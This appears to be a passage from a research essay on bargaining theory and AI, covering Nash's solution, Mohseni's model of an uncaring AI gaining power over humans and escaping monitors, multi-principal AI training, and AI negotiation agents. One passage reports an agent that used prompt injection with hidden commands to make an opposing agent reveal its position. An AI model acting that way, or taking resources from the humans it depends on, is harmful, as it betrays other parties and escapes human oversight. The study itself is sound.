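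The model is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps. At each step in the last quarter to two-fifths of the process, the researchers add a correction that pushes the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from outcomes that leave someone below the disagreement point. On the synthetic data, correcting from the first step reached 59 per cent of the best possible product instead of 99, because the early estimates were too noisy for the correction to help.

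They tested it on synthetic negotiations and on two datasets of human negotiations. People divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip in CaSiNo, and books, hats and balls in Deal or No Deal. The table gives the product of gains as a percentage of the product at Nash's solution.

| Data | Network trained to reproduce the data | Diffusion model without correction | Diffusion model with correction |
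|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40.10% | 24.29% | 99.45% |
| CaSiNo | 0.03% | 5.64% | 54.24% |
| Deal or No Deal | 61.83% | 67.47% | 88.67% |

With the correction, the model never left a party below the disagreement point. These results support the view that imitating human bargainers is a poor way to find Nash's solution, but the percentages probably overstate the model's performance, because Singh and colleagues chose the strength and timing of the correction by its performance on the test data. The correction also assumes that all feasible utility pairs lie within a circle of radius 1, which real negotiators wouldn't know. Once the model has produced a pair of utilities, somebody still has to find a division of the firewood that yields them.

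The model works only for two parties and requires their disagreement points as input. Singh and colleagues suggest setting these points equal when the parties are in unequal positions, to measure how much the inequality affects the result, but they report no such test.

### Does bargaining turn power into entitlement?

Someone with more to lose if the talks fail gets a worse deal. In the care example, changing the resident's fallback changes the settlement even if neither she nor her daughter changes her mind about the sensors. If the care home were as bad for the resident as constant surveillance, with a utility of 0, Nash's rule would raise monitoring from 0.39 to 0.47. If she could instead live with her sister, which she rates at 0.5 and her daughter considers no safer than the home, monitoring would fall to 0.27.

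The philosopher Richard Braithwaite accepted this kind of result in a short 1955 book applying game theory to ethics. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. Each would most like to play alone. If that is impossible, Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew prefers both playing to silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play whatever Luke does, and Braithwaite awarded him about three evenings in five.

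John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that giving people shares according to their power to threaten is not a conception of justice. Amartya Sen had made the related point a year earlier that when jobs are scarce, workers may accept miserable wages because they would otherwise starve. Bargaining theory may correctly predict those wages, but that does not make them fair.

Nash's first paper can be read both ways, since it describes the solution as what each party should expect to get and also as a fair bargain. It avoids the problem of threats by assuming that neither party can affect the other without consent. Nash (1953) dropped this assumption in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. There, the parties choose threats that fix the disagreement point, so a party can gain from a threat that would hurt the other party more than itself. Nash explains that what the parties could actually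 do is not essential information in this theory, because only their attitudes to the results count. A disagreement utility of 0.2 therefore has the same effect on the solution whether it comes from bad luck or from blackmail.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that moral rules are what rational people would agree to under fair starting conditions. To exclude blackmail, he required that nobody start the bargaining with an advantage gained by making the other party worse off than she would have been in his absence. In his example, masters offer to stop coercing their slaves in return for voluntary service. Both sides would gain, but once the coercion ended, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier's constraint is thus partly a claim about which agreements rational people will keep.

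For two parties, Gauthier's rule for dividing the gains coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Suppose the resident could have lived with her sister, but her daughter persuaded the sister to refuse so that the care home would be the only alternative. Gauthier's constraint resets the resident's starting utility from 0.2 to 0.5, and monitoring falls from 0.40 to 0.27. Suppose instead that there is no sister, and the daughter threatens to stop paying the rent on the resident's flat. Without her daughter, the resident would have been in the home anyway, so her starting utility stays at 0.2.

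Sen's objection still applies in the second case. The constraint removes advantages that come from harming the other party, but it leaves the effects of poverty, illness and luck. It also requires knowing how someone would have fared without the other party, which is a strange question to ask about a mother and her daughter. Moral theories that bargain inside a single system have no natural fallback either. And a party with enough power may see no reason to accept the constraint.

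### Mohseni's model of humans and AI

Power could become very unequal between people and advanced AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that the two will stay on good terms because they will still need each other. The argument depends on distinguishing a party's no-interaction baseline from its disagreement point. The baseline is what the party would have without the other party. The disagreement point is what it would have if bargaining failed, which may be less because the other party could harm it. Gauthier wants bargaining to start from something like the baseline, but bargaining by itself guarantees only the disagreement point.

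In the model, humans get a share x of all resources and AI systems get the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of the resources humans hold. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can match their old payoff with a share of 1/s. With s = 5, they need a share of 0.2.

The AI's output is proportional to its share of the resources, but it needs human labour and institutions to be fully productive. If humans get less than a minimum share x̄, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction θ of its full level. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. It ranges from 0, where the AI produces nothing without humans, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

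Suppose the AI does not care about humans at all. If it took everything, it would produce θ times its full potential. If it leaves a sufficient share x to humans, it produces 1 − x times that potential, so it gains from the exchange only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans gain only if x is above 1/s. An exchange that benefits both is therefore possible exactly when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s).

With s = 5 and x̄ no higher than 0.2, the AI's independence must stay below 0.8. The condition does not include the AI's capability, because greater capability raises its output with and without humans in the same proportion.

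Even when the condition holds, humans may get a bad deal. Suppose s = 5, θ = 0.5 and x̄ = 0.05, and failed bargaining would cost humans half their old payoff. Any human share between 0.2 and 0.5 would benefit both sides. With equal bargaining power, Nash's rule gives humans a share of 0.24 and a payoff of 0.70, above their baseline. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, the human share falls to 0.08 and the payoff to 0.32, half of what it was before AI. That agreement is efficient, and both sides would accept it.

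Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition held for 62 per cent of them, but only 37 per cent produced a bargain that benefited both sides without any care on the AI's part. Bargaining power accounts for the difference. These figures depend on the ranges of parameters and are not probabilities. In a smaller sample, exchange benefited both sides in 36 per cent of cases under Nash's rule, 39 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 59 per cent under equal gains. Of the three rules, only equal gains depends on the units of utility, which are arbitrary, and Mohseni attributes its higher figure to them.

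Humans have a second kind of leverage if they can make the AI worse off when bargaining fails. With s = 5 and a fully independent AI, humans would need to be able to destroy more than a fifth of the AI's potential output to stay above their baseline. But the AI would then be better off without humans, so the relationship would no longer benefit both.

If humans have neither kind of leverage, they stay above their baseline only if the AI gives enough weight to their welfare. If the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that its use for extra resources keeps growing without limit relative to what humans need, the necessary weight approaches 100 per cent as capability grows. If its goals can be satisfied, a smaller weight is enough.

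Mohseni also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, the losses humans can impose shrink relative to its output, humans lose more if bargaining fails, and the AI's bargaining power grows. The first assumption matters most for exchange. If new tasks for people keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1. Higher productivity also relaxes the condition. At s = 20, humans need a share of only 0.05, so exchange can benefit both until θ reaches 0.95, provided x̄ is equally small. But at θ = 1, no increase in productivity helps, because an indifferent AI loses something with every unit it leaves to humans.

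Even if several AI systems bid for human cooperation, they raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, which is zero once θ reaches 1. Competition among humans lowers their share. When several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Competition among AI systems can also favour the uncaring ones if systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose caring systems leave humans a share of 0.2, while monitors catch half of the uncaring ones and confiscate 30 per cent of their resources. Uncaring systems then lose 0.15 on average, less than the 0.2 that caring systems give up, so they keep more resources.

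One response is to secure good terms early. Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt its development, because a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Another response is to rely on law, much as Gauthier relied on a constraint, which in the model would raise the human disagreement point back to the baseline. But the constraint has to be enforced after humans have lost their leverage. Mohseni argues that enforcement would have to come from either another AI, whose own care for humans then matters, or a restriction built into the AI itself, which is already a form of alignment.

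## One system for several people, or one agent for each

The bargaining rules in the last section assume that the parties agree about the facts and differ only in what they want. People who share an AI system may disagree about both. The resident may think she is unlikely to fall, while her daughter expects a fall within a year. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied how a machine should serve two owners who differ in both their beliefs and their goals. One motivation was to prevent arms races, since two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do may each rush to build their own.

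### Priorities that follow predictions

When the owners have the same beliefs, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that every Pareto-efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch showed that fixed weights can be inefficient when beliefs differ. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each rates a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

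With equal fixed weights, the robot splits the cake and each person gets 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each now expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet that each expects to win.

Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-efficient only if, at every step, it maximizes

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂]

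for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that party i's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions, and Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is that party's expected utility by its own beliefs. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, and the first party gave what happened a probability of 0.8 while the second gave it 0.2. The products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After five such observations in a row, the second party's weight is about 0.001. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, but here it changes how much each party's wishes count.

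In the care example, suppose the daughter thinks the probability of a fall this year is 0.8 and the resident thinks it is 0.2. They will set the monitoring level at the end of the year, and a fall would not change how either of them feels about the sensors. Equal fixed weights give m = 0.25, as in the first section. Shifting weights lead to constant monitoring if there is a fall and almost no monitoring otherwise. The table shows each woman's expected utility, calculated with her own probabilities.

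| Arrangement | m after a fall | m after no fall | Resident expects | Daughter expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Shifting weights | 1 | 0.016 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Shifting, but nobody falls below her disagreement point | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Both women prefer shifting weights to fixed ones. But their beliefs contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong about what she will gain. The cake example has the same problem. Alice and Bob's utilities add up to 40 if they split the cake, but only 30 if they bet on its colour, whatever the colour turns out to be.

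The daughter's better forecast also does not show that safety matters more than privacy. Critch acknowledges that it is counterintuitive to give the better forecaster more influence over goals, and defends doing so only on grounds of efficiency, because the parties would otherwise pass up a deal they both want. The theorem also requires that each party know the other's beliefs and still disagree. If the daughter has spoken to her mother's doctor, the resident should reconsider her own estimate before betting on it.

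### Whether the loser keeps the deal

The resident and her daughter both accepted the bet in the table's second arrangement beforehand, but whichever of them loses it has a reason to end the agreement. If the resident falls, she lives under constant surveillance, which gives her a utility of 0, while the care home would give her 0.2. If she does not fall, her daughter gets 0.125, while the care home would give her daughter 0.3.

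Critch and Russell (2017) therefore write in *Servant of Many Masters* that such contracts may make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to honour them once the implicit bets are settled. One way to keep them willing is to limit the stakes, as in the table's last row. If the monitoring level always stays between 0.09 and 0.8, neither woman does worse than in the home, and both still expect more than they would with fixed weights.

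This works only if the disagreement point can be foreseen. A nation that loses influence over a shared AI system may by then have the means to build its own, which raises its disagreement point above what the contract allowed for. The contract then needs outside enforcement, or a system that the losing party cannot take back. Critch and Russell leave this open because, in their model, the parties' involvement ends once they have chosen the policy. They note that real parties usually remain part of the system's environment.

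### Two ways to train on divided opinion

Critch's theorem also does not specify the starting weights. With weights of 1 and 0, a policy that serves only one party is still Pareto-efficient. Developers who train a chatbot on many people's judgements face the same choice of weights, even if they never make it explicitly. Two methods named after Nash handle divided opinion differently, one using his equilibrium and the other his bargaining solution.

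Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then becomes a game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer wins. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate,

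π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an answer from π beats one from π′. In practice, the language model produces one answer, a rival policy built from earlier versions of the model produces another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, and a tie counts as winning 50 per cent of the time. If the rival gives B, answering A wins 60 per cent of the time and answering B ties. If the rival gives A, answering A ties and answering B wins 40 per cent of the time. A is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so the equilibrium policy always gives A.

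So far this is the same as maximizing a single reward. The two methods give different results when majority preferences form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups choose among three answers, and each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. Suppose 30 per cent of the population prefers answer 2 to answer 1, 35 per cent prefers 1 to 3, and 35 per cent prefers 3 to 2. Each answer beats one rival and loses to the other. A reward model scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so maximizing the reward yields answer 1 every time, and a small change in the group sizes could switch the choice to answer 2. The equilibrium gives answers 1, 2 and 3 in 35, 35 and 30 per cent of cases, and these shares change only gradually with the population.

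The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. This guarantee holds for the game without regularization, the usual penalty for straying from the starting model. With the penalty, the policy still gives B some of the time. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives A about 73 per cent of the time. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that simply training a model against itself to reach the equilibrium can be unstable, and added a stabilizing step with a proof that the final model converges.

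The bargaining approach treats the two groups as parties. Each has utility 1 when the system gives its preferred answer and 0 otherwise, and the disagreement point is 0. If p is the probability of A, Nash's product weighted by group size is

p^0.6 · (1 − p)^0.4,

which is largest at p = 0.6. The system therefore gives A 60 per cent of the time. Without the weights, it would give each answer half the time, however small the minority.

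| | Always A | A 60 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's utility | 1 | 0.6 |
| Minority's utility | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average over everybody | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Win rate against a policy that always gives A | 50% | 46% |

The bargaining policy lacks the first method's guarantee, since it loses to always giving A, but it does guarantee each group at least its population share of the utility the group would have if it could dictate the outcome. Suppose uᵢ is group i's utility at the maximum of the weighted product and wᵢ is its population share. No alternative with utilities u′ᵢ can make the sum of wᵢ · u′ᵢ/uᵢ exceed 1, because a small step towards it would then raise the product. For the alternative that is best for group i, that group's own term therefore cannot exceed 1 either, so uᵢ is at least wᵢ times the group's best possible utility.

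Which guarantee matters more depends on the question. Alternating between two tones of voice is a reasonable compromise, but a system that gives the minority's answer about a drug dose 40 per cent of the time is dangerous. Neither rule is needed where each user can have the answer they prefer, but the conflict remains for shared outcomes, such as a single policy on what the system refuses to do. Cai and colleagues add that methods of the second kind depend strongly on the welfare function the designers choose.

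### Why people misreport their values

Both methods assume honest reports. Suppose both groups rate a third answer, the compromise C, at 0.7. Weighted Nash bargaining then always gives C. But if the majority claims to rate C at only 0.5, the rule gives A 20 per cent of the time and C 80 per cent. The majority's true utility rises from 0.7 to 0.76, and the minority's falls from 0.7 to 0.56.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in assistance games with several principals, where the machine tries to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs while each person cares about their own. People therefore no longer share the machine's payoff, which gave a single person a reason to teach it honestly.

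The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits how well any design can prevent misreporting. If at least three outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences over them, the only rule under which nobody ever gains by misreporting is a dictatorship. Allan Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. The ones that are safe from misreporting are lotteries over rules in which one person chooses and rules that allow only two outcomes. For example, a system could pick a person at random and give that person's favourite answer. Nobody has a reason to lie, but the system never gives the compromise C, which is worth 0.7 to both groups. Instead, the majority gets 0.6 on average and the minority 0.4.

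People can also mislead a machine through their behaviour. Suppose two flatmates teach a thermostat by setting it themselves, and it adopts the average of their settings. Ana wants 20°C and Ben wants 22°C, so honest settings give 21°C. If Ben sets 24°C instead, the average rises to the 22°C he wants. Ana can then set 16°C to bring it down to 20°C, and they can keep countering each other until they reach the limits of the dial. If it runs from 14°C to 26°C, Ana ends up at 14°C and Ben at 26°C, which gives 20°C. Ana gets the temperature she wants only because the dial has more room below her ideal than above Ben's. In a group of N people, one person can move the average to their ideal by demonstrating N times that ideal minus the sum of the others' demonstrations, if the dial's range allows it.

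Fickinger and colleagues showed that such manipulation is feasible in realistic tasks, at least against a widely used family of algorithms that match the average features of the demonstrations. For these algorithms, a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration. They compare this manipulation to what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

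### What honest reporting requires

One way around the theorem is to rule out some preferences. Suppose three flatmates each have one ideal temperature and like others less the further they are from it. The thermostat can then be set to the middle of the three ideals. Someone who wants it warmer than that gains nothing by exaggerating, because the middle value doesn't change. But in many real choices, the options have no natural order as temperatures do.

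Fickinger and colleagues propose a "collegial" mechanism, in which the machine learns people's preferences from what they do for their own benefit. Let β be how much the direct results of that work matter to a person compared with what the machine does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, honesty is always best when β is greater than M. A person who misleads the machine gives up at least one unit of direct reward, which is worth β to them, and can gain at most M from what the machine does.

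With rewards from 0 to 10, people's own work would therefore have to matter more than ten times as much as the machine's. Smaller stakes still help. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that when three voters choose among three options by plurality, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth as β rises from 0 to 1. The method suits a robot that watches people cook their own dinner, but it is a poor fit for RLHF because raters compare answers to other people's questions and are seldom affected by the answer they choose.

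Payments are the more usual remedy. An earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) describes the principle that people bear the costs their strategic behaviour imposes on others. Suppose three organizations share a model and must choose between two ways of fine-tuning it. The first values option A at 6, and the others value option B at 4 and 1. The system chooses A, and the first organization pays 5, the total the others lose. Exaggerating would not change its payment. If A were worth only 3 to it, claiming 6 would win A at a loss of 2. The same scheme works with three or more options.

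However, it assumes that the parties can express their values in money, which favours the rich, that they do not collude, and that they are indifferent to one another. In the example, the second organization could raise its claim from 4 to 4.9 at no cost to itself, and the first would then pay 5.9. A competitor might do that out of spite, while a friend might understate its claim. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) proves that this weakness is general. When everyone shares one outcome and cares even slightly about the others' utilities, the only truthful mechanisms, even with payments, are dictatorships and choices between two outcomes. The resident and her daughter care a lot about each other, so a payment scheme would not make their reports reliable.

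Researchers have applied mechanism design directly to training on human feedback. Cai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Sun and colleagues and by Hao and Duan on truthful reporting and on how much to weight each party's feedback. Giving more weight to people whose reports prove accurate can reward honesty about facts, because the facts may become known later. But no later observation will show whether the resident exaggerated her dislike of the sensors.

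### One agent for each person

All these mechanisms require someone to decide which parties to include. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system can work well and transparently but still be misaligned if it serves one group of principals at another's expense. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a question of governance that better training alone cannot settle.

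The alternative is to give each person an agent that negotiates for them. If the agent has no other interests, person and machine share a payoff again, so the person has no reason to mislead it. Nobody has to choose a common set of weights either. But the agents may still bluff each other, and the results now depend on how well each one bargains.

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition to find out what makes such an agent effective. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other in three settings: the sale of a chair, a lease between landlord and tenant, and a job offer. The chair sale was only about price, while the other two involved several issues and allowed both sides to gain by trading concessions. This produced about 120,000 negotiations.

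The researchers had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often, so they earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, but they got less than cold agents did from the deals they made. Dominant agents got more from their deals but created less value jointly with the other side. These are correlations, and warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways.

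The agent that claimed the most value for itself did so through prompt injection. Its messages contained hidden commands that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4 per cent in the competition. The overall winner had instructions to prepare thoroughly before negotiating and to keep its reasoning secret. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction.

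All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions, not models. It measured success in points, and nobody's own money was at stake.

In theory, negotiators with a better fallback should make use of it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested whether language models do so by giving buyers and sellers strong or weak fallbacks, along with little or much time pressure. The models largely ignored how strong their position was. Weak sellers still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. Final prices clustered at the edges of the range that both sides could accept. When models ignore leverage, the stronger side loses some of its advantage, but a price at the edge of that range still gives one side nearly all of the gain.

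### What a weaker agent costs

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the best evidence on trading real goods. It describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Agents with a budget of $100 each then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

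Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, including the one that counted, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The random assignment makes it possible to estimate what a weaker agent costs:

- People with Opus made about two more deals each.
- For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference is about an eighth of it.
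- A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller.

Instructions mattered much less than the model. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, an aggressive style made no significant difference.

The weaker agents' users did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. If people cannot tell that their agent is costing them money, they will not switch to a better one, and competition among providers will do little to close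 the gap.

The mixed markets were simulated, so nobody in the experiment was actually worse off for having a weaker agent. Prices exist only for deals that went through, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals. The participants were also colleagues trading for fun, and agents may exploit each other much more in a market of companies and strangers.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied that kind of market, with agents negotiating supply contracts while each side had private information. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for their own side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with between 0 and 0.6 per cent for mid-range and top models. More capable models also created more value in total. But the company that made a model was a better predictor of who got the larger share than the model's capability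 rank, so paying for the strongest model does not ensure a larger share.

How patient the agent was instructed to be had the strongest influence on the division, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation. In the haggling models of the last section, the parties' patience is a given, but here the firm can set its agent's patience as it likes, whatever the firm's real cost of delay. The best setting varied with the model and with whether the agent was buying or selling, so a firm would have to test its own agent to find it.

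Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models have software check that every contract is profitable before the agent accepts it. In bargaining terms, the check enforces the disagreement point. It would block the 19.2 per cent of contracts that lose money, but would allow a contract that leaves the firm a dollar better off and gives the rest of the gain to the other side.

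## Negotiation simulated inside one system

The agents in the last section negotiated for people who had stated their preferences. A single AI system can also simulate a negotiation internally. One reason is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory or value is correct. The system imagines a representative for each theory and acts on the deal they would reach. Another reason is that the system may be unable to consult the people a decision affects, so it has to work out what they would have agreed to. Both simulations can use Nash's product of gains, but only the second represents people who may later object to the outcome.

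### Why expected moral value needs a common scale

Suppose the elderly resident falls, gets up unhurt, and asks the care system not to tell her daughter. The system gives 60 per cent credence, or degree of belief, to a theory on which only people's welfare matters, and 40 per cent to a theory on which one must keep confidences. The table scores three options under each theory. The numbers come from an abstract example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019).

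| Option | Welfare theory | Confidentiality theory |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the daughter | 1 | 0 |
| Urge the resident to tell her daughter herself | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Keep the secret | 0 | 1 |

The approach with the most support among philosophers treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. For each option, it multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. Telling the daughter gets 0.6, urging the resident gets 0.7 and keeping the secret gets 0.4, so the system urges the resident.

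However, the units of the two columns are as arbitrary as those of any utility scale. If we multiply every score in the confidentiality column by 10, the totals become 0.6, 3.2 and 4, and the system keeps the secret. To add the scores, someone has to decide how bad a broken confidence is in units of welfare, and neither theory specifies this. The problem arises even between similar theories. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, gives the example of an action that adds 5 units to total happiness and lowers average happiness by 2. Someone undecided between total and average utilitarianism has no obvious way to trade one against the other.

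A common scale would leave a second problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Because people kill so many insects, this theory could dominate someone's decisions even if she thought it almost certainly false. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less sure this is always a fault. Someone who is nearly certain that only consequences matter may still refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because of a lingering belief that killing is wrong whatever the consequences.

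Following the most credible theory avoids both problems, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent to one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to a ban on pork. Under the theory she finds most credible, she should order the pork pie, which she is 60 per cent sure is wrong. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Lentil curry is only 30 per cent likely to be permissible by these theories' strict standards, but none of them gives a strong reason against it.

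### The moral parliament

Bostrom, working with Ord, suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then vote. They believe a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

In the care example, 60 delegates represent welfare and 40 represent confidentiality. If they all voted for their first choice, the lottery would give the welfare delegates an expected score of 0.6 and the confidentiality delegates 0.4. Urging the resident gives both sides 0.7, so they agree to vote for it. If the welfare delegates knew that the largest bloc wins, they would have no reason to compromise and would vote to tell the daughter.

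Delegates can also trade votes across decisions. Bostrom describes a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism. Her parliament might have her live selfishly but give part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would yield on every other decision in return.

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament needs no common scale and resists fanaticism, since a theory's voting power depends only on its credence. They also claim that the pretended lottery protects minorities, but this holds only if the delegates have something to trade. If the care system's only decision were whether to tell the daughter or keep the secret, the 60 welfare delegates would always win. An actual lottery would give the minority theory some influence, but it would sometimes make the system act on a theory it considers almost certainly false.

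A simulation has one advantage over a real parliament. Its designer can stipulate that the delegates never learn how the vote works and never misreport their preferences, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the last section is no obstacle. But the designer also has to specify how the delegates negotiate. Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would choose the curry, but they acknowledge that the example has too little structure to prove it.

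### Bargaining among theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with a formula. They use the weighted Nash product from the last section, with each theory's credence in place of a group's size:

(u₁ − d₁)^c₁ · (u₂ − d₂)^c₂,

where uᵢ and dᵢ are theory i's scores for an option and for the disagreement point, and cᵢ is the credence in it. If both disagreement scores are 0, the care system urges the resident whenever its credence in the welfare theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying a column by 10 changes nothing. It also makes no difference whether the designer lists utilitarianism once with a credence of 0.6 or as two identical versions with 0.3 each, because the exponents add up to the same number.

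The difficulty is the disagreement point. If talks between the resident and her daughter fail, something happens, such as a move to a care home. Nothing happens when moral theories fail to agree, because their bargaining is only a metaphor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, and in the care example, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, they lead to different choices:

| Disagreement point | Scores (welfare, confidentiality) | What the system does |
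|---|---|---|
| The lowest score on each theory | (0, 0) | Urges the resident |
| A lottery that follows one theory, drawn according to credence | (0.6, 0.4) | Urges the resident with 88% probability, tells the daughter with 12% |
| Doing nothing, if the system sends no alerts by default | (0, 1) | Keeps the secret |
| Doing nothing, if the system sends alerts by default | (1, 0) | Tells the daughter |

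In the last two rows, the default is already the best outcome under one theory, so no alternative is better under both and the system keeps the default. It does so even if it is 99 per cent confident in the other theory, which means a factory setting for alerts would decide the moral question.

Using the lowest scores avoids this but makes the result depend on options nobody would choose. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker with four applications is unsure whether only humans matter or all sentient creatures do. Three of the applications are serious, and the fourth is a migraine study that would inject rats with one random chemical after another.

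| Application | All creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and only the first three applications, the lowest scores are 10 and 0, and the rule selects disease eradication. Adding the rat study lowers the 10 to −50, and the rule then selects cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend taking the lowest scores only from Pareto-efficient options, which excludes the rat study and restores the original choice.

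A harder problem is how to divide up decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, under which the donation matters more, and common-sense morality, under which the choice about killing matters more.

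| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions together, then under the rule she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If she takes them one at a time, each decision has only two options, and the theories rank them in opposite orders. Under the rule she should then toss a fair coin for each decision, which gives an expected score of 0 on both theories. Adding up credence-weighted scores gives the same answer whether she takes the decisions together or separately, as long as the two issues are independent under each theory.

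The parliament has the same weakness, since delegates can trade votes only on decisions that come before them together. Newberry and Ord note that one session covering every choice in a lifetime would solve the problem but is impossible in practice. They suggest convening the parliament for decisions where it seems appropriate. That is reasonable for a person, but an AI system that makes thousands of small decisions a day would need a definite rule for grouping them.

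Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the rule handles compromise. Many donors who are unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more want to split their money. If value rises in proportion to spending, the rule allows a split but ranks it equal to tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one cause, and few of these donors would be just as happy with the coin.

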